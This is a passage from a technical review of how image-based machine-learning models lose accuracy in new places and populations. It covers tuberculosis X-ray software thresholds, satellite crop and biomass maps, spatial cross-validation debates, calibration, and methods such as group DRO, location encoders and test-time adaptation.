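Sensitivity is the medical name for recall. Raising t lowers sensitivity and raises specificity. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the scores separate the two groups across all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

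Suppose a new X-ray machine lowers every score by 20 points. The software still ranks patients in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change. But a threshold of 50 now flags only people who would have scored at least 70 on the old machine, so the programme misses more cases.

Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues (2024), in *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs in a tuberculosis prevalence survey*, tested 12 commercial products on X-rays from 258 people with confirmed tuberculosis and 516 without it, all from South Africa's national survey of 2017 to 2019. The two best products, Lunit and Nexus, separated the two groups well, with an AUC of about 0.90. Thresholds from earlier evaluations of the same software versions did much worse.

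| Product | Earlier threshold | Sensitivity in the earlier evaluation | Sensitivity in South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD4TB | 50 of 100 | 90% | 64% |
| CAD4TB | 46 of 100 | over 95% | 66% |
| InferRead | 0.538 of 1 | over 95% | 76% |
| qXR | 0.441 of 1 | over 95% | 83% |

To detect 90% of the cases in this sample, CAD4TB needed a threshold of 3. At that threshold, it correctly classified only 56% of the people without tuberculosis as negative.

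Lunit comes from South Korea, while RADIFY, the weakest product at most settings, comes from a South African company. A developer's location is a poor guide to how well its software will work there, though the training images may have come from elsewhere. The sensitivities are probably somewhat overestimated for all products, because Qin and colleagues could not include people who had no laboratory test. These were people with neither symptoms nor an X-ray that a survey doctor considered abnormal.

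The right threshold can also vary within a country. Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, tested version 7 of CAD4TB, the version Qin and colleagues used, on 6,524 people. Some were patients with symptoms at health facilities in South Africa and Lesotho, and the others had taken part in a national survey in Lesotho. The threshold that gave 90% sensitivity for the South African patients was 29, nearly ten times the threshold in Qin and colleagues' survey sample.

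| Group | Threshold for 90% sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Patients at health facilities | 27 | 0.87 |
| Lesotho survey | 16 | 0.85 |
| HIV-negative | 9 | 0.86 |
| HIV-positive | 29 | 0.87 |
| No earlier tuberculosis | 16 | 0.89 |
| Earlier tuberculosis | 38 | 0.76 |

One likely reason is that the patients differ. People go to a clinic when they have symptoms, often after the disease has left clear marks on their lungs. A community survey also finds early cases, which have fainter marks and get lower scores. About 80% of the confirmed cases in Vukuzazi had no symptoms.

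The threshold needed for 90% sensitivity may also depend on the X-ray machine. It ranged from 7 to 39 across five X-ray systems, but that range is uncertain because the system with the highest threshold had only 17 tuberculosis cases, so one case more or less changes its sensitivity by 6 percentage points. Every South African patient was X-rayed on a type of machine that was not used in the Lesotho sample, so Nzimande and colleagues cannot separate the effect of country from that of equipment.

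Even if a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, it produces more false alarms for each case it finds where the disease is rarer. WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, which explains its advice on CAD, puts tuberculosis prevalence below 5% in typical screening populations and at 10–20% among patients at clinics. Among 1,000 clinic patients of whom 150 have tuberculosis, a test with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity would flag 135 people with the disease and 255 without it, so the laboratory would do about three tests for each case found. Among 1,000 villagers of whom 10 have the disease, the same test would flag 9 people with it and 297 without it, which means 34 laboratory tests per case. A programme with few laboratory tests may have to raise the threshold in the village and miss more cases.

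Changing the threshold cannot make a model better at distinguishing people with active tuberculosis from people without it, as the last row of the table shows. Healed tuberculosis leaves scars that resemble active disease. In Qin and colleagues' sample, qXR with a threshold of 0.5 cleared 87% of uninfected people who had never had tuberculosis, but only 37% of those who had. Raising the threshold for former patients would clear more of them but also miss more new disease. This is close to concept shift in maps, because the same marks on an X-ray have a different probability of indicating active disease in former patients than in other people.

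### WHO's advice on local calibration

Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended CAD in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over. In its guideline, WHO considers it essential to calibrate the threshold for each product, setting and population. In the evaluations behind the guideline, programmes set to about 90% sensitivity for screening had specificities from 23% to 66%. Human readers were just as inconsistent across settings, with specificities from 14% to 63%.

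WHO approved six products in June 2025, according to EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), but approval does not fix a threshold. According to Nguyen, Le-Quy and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026), WHO's guidance is to choose a target sensitivity, find the threshold that meets it on local patients, and check again after substantial software updates. In Nzimande and colleagues' data, the threshold for 90% sensitivity was 52 in version 6 of CAD4TB and about 21 in version 7, so a clinic that installed the update and kept its old setting would have missed many more cases.

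WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters* (2021) explains how to run a calibration study. Everyone in the study has an X-ray and a laboratory test, whatever the software's score, because otherwise nobody would know how many cases the software missed. The number of confirmed cases needed to estimate a sensitivity s to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, is

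n = 1.96² × s(1 − s) / d²

Estimating a sensitivity of 90% to within 5 percentage points takes 138 tuberculosis cases. At a clinic where 20% of patients have the disease, finding that many means testing 690 people. In a community where 2% have it, it means testing 6,900, and where 0.5% have it, 27,600. WHO warns that the cost may become prohibitive below 1%. At the survey's overall rate, the Vukuzazi pilot would have contained only about 11 cases, and its team calibrated against the radiologist's readings instead.

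A programme can reduce the work by using stored X-rays from people whose laboratory results it already knows. It needs X-rays from only 276 people, 138 with tuberculosis and 138 without, but they have to resemble the people it will screen. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler procedure, developed for a screening project that was already running in Manila.

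### Which causes satellites share

Gaps in the training data cause errors with all these kinds of image. Models fail on flat Caribbean roofs, bars of dish soap and unfamiliar crops for much the same reason, and higher resolution would not fix this. Differences in class frequency also affect all of them. Where tuberculosis is rare, a larger share of the cases sent to the laboratory are false alarms, just as scarce cropland lowers a map's precision in Mali.

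Thresholds probably cause more map errors than satellite researchers have recognised. The rice mappers in Telangana lowered their threshold for the rise in NDVI where fields were tiny. On average, the published African cropland maps missed half the cropland in Tanzania but marked too much in Kenya. Thresholds set too high for Tanzania and too low for Kenya would produce that pattern, but so could differing definitions of cropland. Map-makers could find out by publishing each pixel's probability of being cropland and testing several thresholds on local reference data. If a better threshold restored most of the accuracy, they would not need to retrain the model. Changing the threshold would not have fixed the classifier moved from Mali to Uganda, which could not tell maize from sorghum at all.

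Pixel size is mostly a satellite problem. A photographer can step closer to a leaf and a drone can fly lower, but a Sentinel-2 pixel stays 10 metres wide however small the field. Timing is also harder for satellites, because a crop map usually needs images from particular months, some of them cloudy, while a clinic can take an X-ray on any day and repeat a bad one. However, Sentinel-2 carries the same type of sensor over every country, so map-makers who process all their images in the same way face less variation in equipment than a tuberculosis programme with five kinds of X-ray machine.

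## How to test a model for places it has not seen

Developers have four main ways to test a map model, and the same model can get very different scores depending on which one they use. The table lists them from least to most strict.

| Test design | Choice of test points | What the score estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | A random share of the labelled points | Accuracy at places as close to the training data as the labelled points are to each other |
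| Spatial blocks | All labelled points in certain blocks of land | Accuracy at some distance from the training data |
| Held-out region | All labelled points in a whole region or country | Accuracy in that region without local labels |
| Probability sample | New points drawn at random from the country being mapped | Accuracy of the finished map across that country |

Developers often repeat the first three designs with different test sets. In ten-fold cross-validation, they divide the labelled data into ten parts, or folds. Each fold serves once as the test set while the other nine train the model.

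### Random splits

A random split overstates a model's accuracy in new places when labels come in clusters. Suppose each field supplies five labelled pixels and a developer sets aside a random 10% of all pixels for testing. A test pixel's field is missing from the training data only if the field's other four pixels were also set aside, which has a probability of about 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. Nearly every test pixel therefore shares its crop, soil and planting date with a training pixel from the same field. A model that copied the label of the most similar training pixel could score close to 100% without being able to identify the crop in a new field.

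The same thing happens over much longer distances. In *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) estimated forest biomass in about 60,000 one-kilometre squares from inventories of 11.8 million trees in five central African countries. They then trained a model to predict this biomass from satellite, climate and terrain data. Squares up to about 120 kilometres apart tended to have similar biomass, a pattern known as spatial autocorrelation.

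With random folds, the model had an R² of 0.53 and a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When Ploton and colleagues grouped the squares into 44 geographic clusters and held out one cluster at a time, R² fell to 0.14 and the error rose to 77.5 tonnes. Predicting the average biomass everywhere would have given an error of 82 tonnes, only slightly worse than the model's.

They also tested the model on single squares after removing all training data within a chosen radius of each. R² was 0.50 with nothing removed, about 0.15 at 50 kilometres and almost zero beyond 100 kilometres. A second model, given only each square's coordinates, did about as well at every distance. The satellite, climate and terrain data were enough to locate a square to within about 25 kilometres, so the first model had probably learned to recognise each square's location and return the biomass of nearby squares, which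 is no help in a country without inventories.

A split can also accidentally put the same place in both training and test data. Sialelli and colleagues warn against dividing data by Sentinel-2 tile, the unit in which the images are delivered. Tiles are about 110 kilometres wide but start every 100 kilometres, so roughly a third of each tile's area also appears in neighbouring tiles.

WorldCereal's developers split their samples at random, ignoring location, with 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. The random split matters less for their cropland layer, because they checked the finished map separately at 50,000 randomly drawn sites.

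### Spatial blocks and held-out regions

The developer can keep neighbouring places together by dividing the land into spatial blocks and putting each block entirely into training or testing, sometimes with an empty strip, or buffer, between the two. Sialelli and colleagues advise making blocks much larger than the distance over which the model's errors resemble each other.

Many blocks are probably too small. No point in a 50-kilometre block is more than 25 kilometres from the edge, so if there are training data on all sides, the test is weak evidence of accuracy 100 kilometres from the nearest label. The test of one global canopy height map required only 360 metres between training and test patches. Blocks can also be too large. If the final model will have labels from a landscape, removing that whole landscape from training makes the test harder than the real task. In central Africa, R²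 could be anywhere between 0.50 and zero depending on the distance chosen, so a score from spatial blocks is hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the block size.

Sialelli and colleagues recommend holding out a whole region or type of landscape and checking whether the model's stated uncertainty rises there. They distinguish this from testing on ordinary blocks, which mostly shows whether a model can fill gaps between known places.

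A model's test score depends on which regions are held out. *Filling survey gaps in food security monitoring* (2026) grouped Nigerian states geographically and, in each of five folds, held out one state from each group. It never held out unusual states, such as the capital or isolated areas, on the grounds that they would make the test unrepresentative. That is reasonable for estimating accuracy in a typical state, but the score does not apply to the unusual ones, where a model without local data may do worst.

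Accuracy in a handful of regions is also a weak guide to accuracy in the next one. The best model scored between 12 and 37 mIoU on PLANTEUR's five held-out territories, although part of that spread comes from how the benchmark counts absent crops. A developer who tries many versions of a model and keeps the one that does best on the held-out region has effectively used that region for training. The Nigerian study avoided this by tuning its models only on data from the training states.

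### A fresh sample from the target country

In a probability sample, every location in the country has a known, non-zero chance of selection, so the sample represents the whole map, including places far from any training data. Whether a test point falls near a training point depends only on chance. The estimate of accuracy is unbiased if the reference labels are correct.

Most teams sample rare classes more densely and have to correct for this afterwards. Suppose a map marks 5% of a country as cropland. A team visits 200 random points in that 5% and finds crops at 160 of them, then visits 300 random points in the other 95% and finds crops at 6.

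Cropland correctly mapped = 0.05 × 160/200 = 4.0% of the country

Cropland missed = 0.95 × 6/300 = 1.9% of the country

Recall = 4.0 / (4.0 + 1.9) = 68%

Counting points without weights would give a recall of 160/166, or 96%. The weighted figure is uncertain because it depends on six missed points. Changing the missed area by one standard error in either direction gives a recall between about 60% and 78%. The sample also corrects the map's estimate of total cropland from 5% to 5.9% of the country.

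Poor reference labels can make even a well-drawn sample unreliable. Sialelli and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 30% or more between people who label the same satellite images. They recommend having several people label each point without knowing what the map shows there. Such samples are rare for crop types because they require field visits. A national sample can also contain too few points from its rarest class, as with the ten cropland points in Mali, and a map can fail in one district even when its national average accuracy is high.

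### The dispute over spatial cross-validation

Ploton and colleagues concluded that random splits are invalid for most ecological maps because nearby observations are nearly copies of one another. Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy* that the proposed alternative was worse. They argued that a map's accuracy is its average accuracy over every pixel, including the many close to training data, and that a test that excludes those pixels measures only the hardest part of the map.

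To test this, Wadoux and colleagues treated an existing biomass map of part of the Amazon as the truth, so they could calculate a model's real error everywhere. They drew 500 training points at a time in three patterns (a regular grid, fully random and clustered) and repeated each 500 times. Random cross-validation estimated the error almost correctly for the grid and random points but underestimated it for the clustered points. The two spatial cross-validation methods overestimated the error for all three patterns. Estimates from a separate probability sample were unbiased in all three cases.

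The spatial methods were bound to give pessimistic results in this experiment because Wadoux and colleagues used an exclusion radius of 350 kilometres in a study area 928 kilometres wide. For a test point near the middle, that removed all training data from a quarter of the area, although the real model would have had data there.

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, agree with Ploton and colleagues that random splits overstate the accuracy of most global maps, whose reference data are concentrated in Europe, North America and a few heavily studied sites. They argue that the distances between test and training points should match the distances between the training points and the places to be mapped, rather than be as large as possible. If all the labels come from one cluster, no split can reproduce the longer distances, so nobody can use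 those labels to estimate the map's accuracy elsewhere.

One later method based on this idea, nearest neighbour distance matching, chooses the folds so that test points are about as far from the training data as the map's pixels are from the labelled points. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes free software for tests of this kind. *Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) instead gives the test results different weights. For example, if 60% of the map but only 20% of the test points lie more than 100 kilometres from a label, each of those test points would count three times.

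Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, repeated the Amazon experiment with two more patterns, including one in which all the training data came from outside the mapped area. Distance matching gave reliable estimates whenever at least some training data came from inside the area. When none did, every form of cross-validation, including spatial blocks, was too optimistic. Linnenbrink helped develop the distance-matching method, so an independent test would be useful. The critics have also moved towards this position. All four of the original critics worked on *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (de Bruin, Brus and colleagues, 2022), which Linnenbrink and colleagues count among the studies that found spatial cross-validation too pessimistic except for strongly clustered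 data.

Both sides are right about different maps. If the labels are spread evenly over the country being mapped, a random split is fair and large blocks are too strict. If the labels are clustered, a random split is too generous. Suppose half of a biomass map lies close to the inventories, with an error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, and half lies more than 100 kilometres away, with an error of 82. The error for the whole map is

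√((56.5² + 82²) / 2) = 70 tonnes per hectare

A random split would understate the model's error, and a test using only distant places would overstate it. For a country with no labels, testing on a held-out region is the best substitute for testing in the country itself, but the model may score higher there than it would in that country. Wadoux and colleagues are right that only a probability sample can establish the error in any of these cases.

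### Noise in worst-region accuracy

Worst-region accuracy is often a noisy measure, because small regions usually have few test images. If a model's true accuracy is p and a region has n independent test images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a model's true accuracy is 50%, testing it on 100 images gives a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between about 40% and 60%. Reducing the standard error to 2 points takes 625 images.

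Taking the lowest of several noisy regional scores also biases the result downward. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% in every region and each region has 100 test images. The lowest measured accuracy will average about 44% with five regions, 42% with ten and 41% with twenty. Adding regions to a benchmark can therefore lower the worst-region score even when the model is equally accurate in all of them.

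Images from the same scene increase the noise because the model tends to get them right or wrong together. If the 100 images come from ten scenes and the correlation between results within a scene is 0.3, they give about as much information as 27 independent images, and the standard error is nearly 10 points.

A developer can remove the selection bias by using half of each region's images to find the worst region and the other half to measure accuracy there. This doesn't help with regions that have no test images, where accuracy could be even lower.

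### Warnings without local labels

Several tools try to identify places where a model is likely to fail before anyone has collected labels there.

| Tool | What it needs | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Area of applicability | Input values for the training data and the new area, plus the test folds | A mask of pixels too different from the training data |
| Optimal-transport distance | Images or coordinates from both regions | One distance for each pair of regions |
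| TARDIS | A trained model, familiar images and images from new places | A label for each image, familiar or unfamiliar |
| Conformal prediction | A trained classifier and extra labelled examples | A set of possible labels for each pixel |

The area of applicability method measures how far each new pixel's input values, such as band brightness and rainfall, lie from the nearest training example. The distances that occurred during cross-validation set a limit. Pixels beyond it are outside the area, and Meyer and Pebesma want map-makers to grey them out. In the repeated Amazon experiment, cross-validation estimated the true error better when Linnenbrink and colleagues calculated both only within this area. But the size of the area depends on the test design. Random folds put test points very close to training points, so the limit is tight and the area small. The method can also miss differences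 that the inputs do not record, such as a change in soil.

Optimal transport compares two whole regions by pairing the images of one with those of the other so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. If two training fields have NDVI values of 0.3 and 0.7 and two new fields have 0.4 and 0.8, the best pairing has an average difference of 0.1. Zhang and colleagues did this with embeddings of the images, the locations or both. For each pair of countries, they compared this distance with the accuracy lost when a model from the first country replaced a local model in the second.

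On satellite images of land use from 25 countries, the rank correlation between distance and loss had a magnitude of about 0.65, with distance calculated only from coordinates that a pretrained model had turned into embeddings. The correlation's magnitude was 0.71 for one set of ordinary photographs but only 0.34 for another. Distance can therefore help decide where to collect labels first, but it does not give the accuracy to expect in a particular country.

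TARDIS, described in *Distribution Shifts at Scale* (Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues, 2025), works on single images. It starts with a trained model and two sets of images, one that resembles the training data and one from unknown places. It uses the model's internal activations to sort the unknown images into provisional "familiar" and "unfamiliar" groups, then trains a small classifier to tell the groups apart. In 13 of 17 test set-ups, the provisional labels were nearly as good as they could be. But a model can still classify an unfamiliar image correctly. A different tool, the filter on the global field-boundary map, removed Ethiopian outlines that appeared to be correct.

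Conformal prediction gives a set of labels instead of one. A developer applies the classifier to labelled examples kept apart from training and, for each, records one minus the probability it gave the true label. With 99 examples and a target of 90% of sets containing the true label, the developer takes the 90th smallest of these values. If it is 0.75, the set for a new pixel includes every crop with a probability of at least 0.25. A pixel with probabilities of 55% for maize, 35% for sorghum and 10% for millet gets the set {maize, sorghum}.

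Conformal prediction can give each pixel a set of possible crops that contains the true crop at least 90% of the time on average, if the new pixels come from the same distribution as the labelled examples. This average can hide a region with poor coverage. If the sets contain the true crop 94% of the time on nine-tenths of the land and 54% of the time on the rest, the average is still 90%. Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury (2026) address part of this problem in *Multi-source conformal prediction*. For each new case, they choose the data source with the most similar examples and use those examples to set the threshold for including a label. They prove that coverage holds approximately for new mixes of inputs, provided that the same input has the same label probabilities everywhere.

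### When the same image means a different crop

None of these tools can detect pure concept shift, as in the earlier example of two districts where farmers sow maize and sorghum in opposite orders. Because the images match, every pixel lies inside the area of applicability, the transport distance between the images is zero, and TARDIS detects nothing unfamiliar. If 95% of early curves in the first district came from maize, the conformal set for an early curve would be {maize}, which would contain the true crop only 5% of the time in the second.

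Unlabelled images can help only if regions that look alike also have similar relationships between image and crop. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Chaos Is a LADDER* by assuming that the difference between two regions' prediction rules is at most a constant times the distance between their image styles. The two districts violate this assumption because the distance between their styles is zero but their prediction rules are opposite. Checking the assumption for a new region requires labels from that region.

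A few labels can reveal a large shift. If a map is 90% accurate, the chance that it gets five or fewer of ten randomly chosen fields right is below 0.2%, so ten field visits would almost certainly expose a complete reversal. Showing that accuracy has dropped from 90% to 75% takes about 50 visits. The fields have to be a random sample from the new district, because ten fields beside one road could all belong to the same unusual village.

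### Calibration

A classifier's own confidence is another possible warning, but only if the classifier is well calibrated, meaning that predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. Researchers usually measure this with the expected calibration error (ECE). They group predictions by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps:

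ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of predictions in group b and n is the total. If a model is 90% confident about 100 images and gets 60 right, the ECE is 0.30.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pretrained models on nine datasets, adding simulated cloud and other defects to the images. For each task, they trained only a small output layer on top of the fixed model. On two classification datasets where every model received the same three colour bands, geospatial and general-purpose models were equally well calibrated on clean images, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.02. Under fairly heavy simulated cloud, ECE rose to 0.44 for the geospatial models and 0.25 for the general-purpose ones. Rankings on clean images were also a poor guide to which models would do best on degraded ones.

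The usual fixes did not work. Neither temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence values by one factor, nor averaging several models restored calibration. A third method roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. Having the models abstain when their confidence was low also failed, because under the heaviest cloud they were still confident enough to answer almost every time, even though their accuracy averaged 15%.

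Calibration error in a new region could be larger or smaller than the error these defects cause, because a cloud hides the ground, while an image of a new country can show different ground clearly. The study gives a reason to distrust confidence values that nobody has checked locally, but it does not measure how large the geographic problem is.

Abstention may work better when it does not rely on confidence alone. *SHRUG-FM* (Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues, 2025) combines the model's uncertainty with measures of how unusual the terrain and the embedding are. A small decision tree then decides whether to accept each map of a fire, flood or landslide. The accepted maps failed less often than the full set, and less often than maps selected by uncertainty alone. But the tree is trained on labelled examples of past failures, so it too may miss kinds of failure that are absent from those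 examples.

### What published model papers leave out

A map user choosing a foundation model will find little of this information in print. Corley and colleagues audited 152 papers and found 252 cases in which at least two papers reported the same model, benchmark, metric and test method. The scores differed by at least 5 percentage points in 47 of these cases, and by at least 10 points in 18. One model, CROMA, scored 30.1 mIoU on a cashew-plantation benchmark in one paper and 62.2 in another.

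Most of the repeated scores agree closely, with a median difference of 0.1 points. Some of the large gaps may come from different output layers or data splits that the papers do not describe. Even so, a user who reads that one model beats another by 5 points cannot tell whether the model or the test caused the difference. The user often can't rerun the comparison either, because 39% of the papers released no model weights (the trained values needed to run the model).

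Corley and colleagues ask authors to release weights under a named licence, mark which comparison scores they copied from other papers and report how much results vary between runs. They also want shared core datasets, common testing software and experiments that vary the model and its training data separately. Common software would make scores comparable, but they still wouldn't measure how well a model works in a country missing from the test data.

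Lehmann and colleagues, two of whom worked on the audit, searched the same 152 papers for calibration results and found none. EarthShift also reports only accuracy.

### A minimum test report

Sialelli and colleagues ask map-makers to describe how they drew the reference sample, who labelled it and how they calculated the accuracy and its uncertainty. For a map that will be used outside its training regions, a ministry or aid agency could reasonably ask for the following:

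1. The number, source and year of the training labels in each region, including the regions that have none.
2. The test design, with the distance from test points to the nearest training data and the distance from the map's pixels to the nearest label.
3. The score in each held-out region, next to the score of a map that shows only the commonest class, and a list of any regions never held out.
4. Precision and recall for each important class, by region, with the number of test points and a 95% confidence interval.
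5. The results of a probability sample from the user's own country, with the sampling weights and the rate of disagreement between labellers, or a plain statement that no such sample exists.
6. A mask of unfamiliar areas, with the map's accuracy inside and outside it wherever labels allow the comparison.
7. A comparison of confidence with accuracy in each region, if users will see or rely on the confidence values.
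8. The reference points and model weights, or the reason for withholding them.

Developers can supply most of this from data they already have. The fifth item usually needs new fieldwork, and it is the one to pay for first. If a full national sample is too expensive, checking 50 to 100 randomly chosen fields in the district where the agency plans to use the map would still reveal a large failure.

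## Methods that reduce the regional gap

A developer whose model performs poorly in some regions can retrain it with a different objective, adapt it to unlabelled images from those regions, or use labels collected there. The first two options are cheap but have usually brought small gains in regions absent from training. Local labels help more but are more expensive.

### Minimising the largest regional loss

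Ordinary training minimises a model's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. Errors in a region with few images hardly affect this average. In the WILDS land-use benchmark, 45% of the training images are European and 2% are African.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss in whichever group does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, look for the parameters θ that achieve

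min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ]

where L_g is the model's average loss in group g, here a region. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.20 in Europe and 0.80 in Africa, while another has 0.35 and 0.50. If 98% of the images are European, the average loss is 0.21 for the first model and 0.35 for the second, so ordinary training would choose the first. Group DRO would choose the second, because its largest regional loss is 0.50 instead of 0.80.

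The objective also covers any new place whose data are a mixture of the known regions' data. The loss there is q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1, so it can't exceed the largest L_g. The objective doesn't cover a region that has no training data and is unlike any such mixture. Training can lower every L_g while errors in that region stay the same or grow.

Group DRO changes nothing when a large neural network fits every training image perfectly, because the loss is then zero in every group and both the average and the maximum are already at their minimum. Sagawa and colleagues saw this when they trained networks to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities. Accuracy in the worst group was 41.1% with both ordinary training and group DRO. When they added a strong penalty on large parameter values, which stops the network from memorising its training images,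 worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ordinary training.

They also suggest adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant the developer tunes. This gives small groups more weight, because a model's training loss predicts its errors on new data less reliably for those groups. Europe has 22 times as many images as Africa in the land-use test, so Africa's added term would be 4.7 times as large as Europe's.

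Group DRO has brought no comparable gain on satellite images. In Crasto and Rolf's tests, it raised worst-region accuracy on land use from 47.6% to 50.0%, a difference that could be due to chance, and lowered average accuracy from 67.1% to 65.0%. On the wealth test, the correlation in the worse group fell from 0.45 to 0.41. Crasto and Rolf point out that a label such as "Africa" does not capture the differences within a continent or the similarities between neighbouring ones.

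### Adding each image's location

Crasto and Rolf's own method uses coordinates as well as region labels. A location encoder turns latitude and longitude into a list of numbers, which the model combines with its embedding of the image. Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L_task + α × L_domain

L_task measures errors in the task, such as a wrong land-use class. During training, an extra layer predicts the region from the location encoder's output alone, and L_domain measures the error in that prediction. This pushes the encoder to produce similar outputs for places in the same region. Crasto and Rolf usually set α to 0.2. Developers discard the extra layer after training, so a user needs only an image and its coordinates.

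The version that did best on land use has a separate output layer for each continent and weights these layers by the image's location. The prediction for an image from Turkey can therefore combine the European and Asian layers. Worst-region accuracy rose from 47.6% with ordinary training to 55.8%, while average accuracy fell slightly, from 67.1% to 66.6%. On the wealth test, a different version, which uses the location to rescale and shift the image embedding, raised the correlation from 0.45 to 0.57 in the worse group and from 0.78 to 0.82 overall.

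Most of the gain comes from the coordinates. When Crasto and Rolf replaced them with plain region labels, the land-use score was 51.7% and the wealth score 0.43. When they kept the coordinates but dropped the domain-prediction term, the scores were 54.0% and 0.57, so the term added 1.8 percentage points on land use and nothing on wealth. The term may also lower average accuracy on land use, which was 70.0% without it.

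The 55.8% is the highest of eight scores, from two location encoders, each used in four ways. The others ranged from 49.1% to 53.1%. The version that was best on land use scored only 0.46 on wealth, hardly better than ordinary training, and the version that was best on wealth did worse than ordinary training on a set of species photographs. A developer with a new task would have to try several versions and could expect a smaller gain than the best published one.

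The land-use test covers only regions that are rare in the training data, so its result doesn't show how well the method works in regions that are missing from it. The wealth test is more informative because WILDS holds out whole countries. But all 23 countries are in Africa, so a held-out country usually has neighbours in the training data, and the method might not work as well on a new continent.

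### Adapting to unlabelled images

Satellite images cover regions that have no labels, so several methods use those images to adjust a trained model. Jiang and colleagues train one classifier for each part of the training data and then keep the classifiers fixed. For a new set of images, they measure the distance d between its visual style and that of each part, and weight the nearest classifiers in proportion to exp(−d/τ). With τ = 1, a classifier at distance 1 gets 2.7 times the weight of one at distance 2.

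On the WILDS land-use test, this raised overall accuracy from 46.7% to 50.2% but worst-region accuracy only from 30.7% to 31.5%, a gain well within the variation between runs. Equal weights alone raised overall accuracy to 49.7%, so comparing the images added half a percentage point. Jiang and colleagues divided the training data by year, so their experiment is a weak test of whether data from one region can improve accuracy in another that looks similar.

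Test-time training changes the model itself. In MMEarth-Bench, Gordon and colleagues held out all of Africa and tested the method on five tasks: above-ground plant biomass, three soil properties and the presence of 100 mammal species. Each example is a tile 1.28 kilometres wide with 12 layers of data, including satellite images, elevation, land cover, rainfall and temperature. These layers are available worldwide, so the model can practise reconstructing them in Africa even though it has no African labels. The procedure has four steps:

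1. Outside Africa, train the model to do its task and to reconstruct the 12 layers from the same embedding.
2. For a batch of eight African tiles, measure how badly it reconstructs each layer.
3. Adjust the encoder, the part that produces the embedding, to reduce these errors. Repeat up to five times.
4. Predict the task values for the eight tiles, then restore the original encoder before the next batch.

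If R_m is the reconstruction error for layer m, each adjustment changes the encoder's parameters θ as follows:

θ → θ − (λ / M) × Σ ∇R_m / ‖∇R_m‖

M is the number of layers, and the step size λ is 0.01. The gradient ∇R_m points in the direction that increases the error fastest. Dividing it by its length gives every layer the same influence, whatever its units.

All eight models improved on average, and usually a little more when the tiles in a batch were neighbours. Gordon and colleagues express the gain as a share of the distance to a perfect score, (new − old) / (1 − old). With neighbouring tiles, the gain in Africa ranged from 0.9% for Copernicus-FM, one of the strongest models, to 9.1% for a small model with no pretraining.

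These gains are far too small to close the regional gap. With ordinary fine-tuning, Copernicus-FM scored 0.99 out of 1 for predicting species outside Africa and about 0.44 in Africa. A 0.9% gain would raise the African score by less than 0.005. For soil nitrogen, most models did no better in Africa than predicting the African average everywhere, and for soil carbon the scores mostly remained below that level even after adaptation. Reconstructing rainfall or elevation more accurately gives the model a better description of an African tile, but the model can't learn from this that the same description goes with different soil in Africa.

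### A few local labels

Collecting more labels in regions that already have plenty is a poor substitute for collecting local ones. When Gordon and colleagues increased the species training data from 5% of the full set to all of it, Copernicus-FM's score rose from 0.91 to 0.99 outside Africa but fell from 0.47 to about 0.44 in Africa.

Wolters and colleagues measured how much a small number of local labels helps on PLANTEUR, their crop-mapping benchmark for the French tropics. They trained models on 10, 25, 100 or 1,000 labelled pixels from each of the eight classes. They also tried adding farm data from mainland France, either in full or balanced so that each source supplied the same number of pixels per class. The table gives the mIoU of the fine-tuned OlmoEarth model, which scored 40.82 with all the local training data. A map that shows only background scores 10.07.

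| Training data | 10 per class | 25 per class | 100 per class | 1,000 per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tropical pixels only | 22.05 | 22.03 | 28.83 | 28.35 |
| With balanced mainland data | 25.44 | 23.14 | 30.70 | 31.01 |
| With all mainland data | 20.05 | 25.46 | 27.96 | 30.15 |

The full training set has about 31 million pixels. With 800 of them, 100 per class, the model scores 28.83, which is 61% of the way from the score of an all-background map to the score with full training. Balanced mainland data raises this to 67%. With that data, increasing the pixels per class from 100 to 1,000 makes almost no difference, although the full set still scores about ten points higher. Scores don't rise steadily with the number of labels, so differences of a point or two may be noise.

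Adding all the mainland data can hurt performance because it vastly outnumbers the local labels. The mainland French data contains no sugarcane, bananas, pineapples or tropical tubers, so half the classes appear only in the tropical pixels. With 100 tropical pixels per class, mainland pixels outnumber tropical ones by about 50,000 to 1. A model can reach a low average loss without ever predicting a banana field, and Wolters and colleagues report that most models do this when local labels are few. If the IoU is zero for all four tropical crops, the mIoU cannot exceed 50.

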